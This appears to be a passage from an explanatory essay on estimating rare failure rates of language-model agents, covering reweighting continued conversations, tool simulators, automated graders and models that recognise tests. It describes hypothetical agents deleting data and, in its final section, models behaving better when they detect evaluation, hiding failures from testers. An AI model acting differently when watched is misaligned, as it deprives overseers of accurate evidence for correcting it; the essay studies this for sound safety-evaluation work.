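Suppose an agent deletes the wrong data only in conversations where it has already asked for administrator rights, and in one in 500 of those. The old version asks for these rights in 1% of conversations and the new version in 5%. The new version's true failure rate is therefore 0.0001, but having it continue the old version's conversations gives an estimate of 0.00002, because too few of them include the request. If the new version asked less often than the old one, the estimate would be too high. Reweighting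 by the two versions' probabilities of writing the earlier responses could correct either error in principle, but the weights are again products over every token.

To measure this bias, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4 itself. They conclude that if this bias had been the only source of error, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest errors, including the factor of 21 for the browser trick, came from differences between the test setup and the real product. The study used chat models from one family, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities.

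Older public conversations work less well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), five OpenAI models continued about 100,000 chats from 2023 and 2024. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of 11. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours closest to agent work than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of a factor of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviours, so it seems safe to conclude only that the errors were larger for those six.

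Continuing old conversations makes the test more realistic but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but they have not yet done so.

### Imitated tools

Testers shouldn't run an unreleased agent on live systems, so they may have another language model imitate its tools. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach for safety testing in ToolEmu. Williams and colleagues extended it using about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the imitating model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, and let it execute some commands for real.

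They then showed a separate model one real and one imitated ending of the same run and asked which was real. It picked the imitated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

A simulator can look realistic without producing the same failures as the real system. An imitated database could return plausible results but never time out in the way that leads the agent to delete a backup. Williams and colleagues also report that imitated and real runs of the same model had similar rates of several kinds of misbehaviour. This is better evidence than looking realistic, but similar rates can come from different failures, as with driving simulators.

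A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with imitated and real tools, check the outcome of each run, and report recall and precision for failures. Sorokin and colleagues reported poor recall and precision for driving simulators. No study appears to have reported either measure for language-model agents, so there is no basis yet for calculating how many realistic runs imitated tools could save.

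### Graders save reviews, not runs

Automated graders are the most common cheap source of results in language-model testing. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, the usual way to correct them. This method is a control variate in which human labels are the expensive results and the grader's predictions are the cheap ones.

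For rare failures, even a good grader makes a poor control variate. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of the good runs. Only about 1% of the flagged runs are then failures, so using the grader as a control variate reduces the variance by only about 1%. Having people review all the flagged runs and no others is far more useful, since it cuts the number of reviews by a factor of about 100, although the tester still needs just as many runs.

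Overall agreement with humans is again a poor guide to how many rare failures a grader would catch. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human judgements about which of two answers was better, but those judgements concerned everyday preferences rather than rare failures.

A weak signal also does little to help reviewers choose which conversations to review. OpenAI found that conversations where the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem. Even if reviewers divided their time optimally between the two groups, a twofold difference would reduce the number of reviews needed to estimate the failure rate by at most about 3%.

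Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all failures both times, the forecast matches the measured rate, but both are half the true rate.

### When the model recognizes a test

A language model may notice signs of a test and behave differently, whereas a driving controller responds to the scene in front of it whether or not it is a test. OpenAI states in a post on situational awareness that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reviews further evidence. According to the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the testing organization Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but did not think the results provided much evidence because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

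Suppose an agent never fails when it recognizes that it is being tested, and otherwise fails once in 10,000 runs. If it recognizes 99% of tests, its measured failure rate will be one in a million. Ten million test runs would measure that rate to within about 30%, but the estimate would still be 100 times too low. Importance weights can't correct this, because they reweight runs without changing what the agent does in them. A control variate can, but only if the agent doesn't recognize the high-fidelity runs as tests.

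Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether conversations were tests or real use. It classified as tests 99% to 100% of runs from traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and 5.1% of real conversations that it had continued itself. Tests built from real conversations therefore lack most of the obvious signs that they are tests.

These are averages over mostly ordinary conversations. A failure rate of one in 10,000 depends on a few unusual scenarios, and if those look staged, the agent could recognize nearly all of them as tests without visibly changing the average. OpenAI still recommends targeted tests for severe risks that rarely occur in real use, although models recognize such tests most easily.
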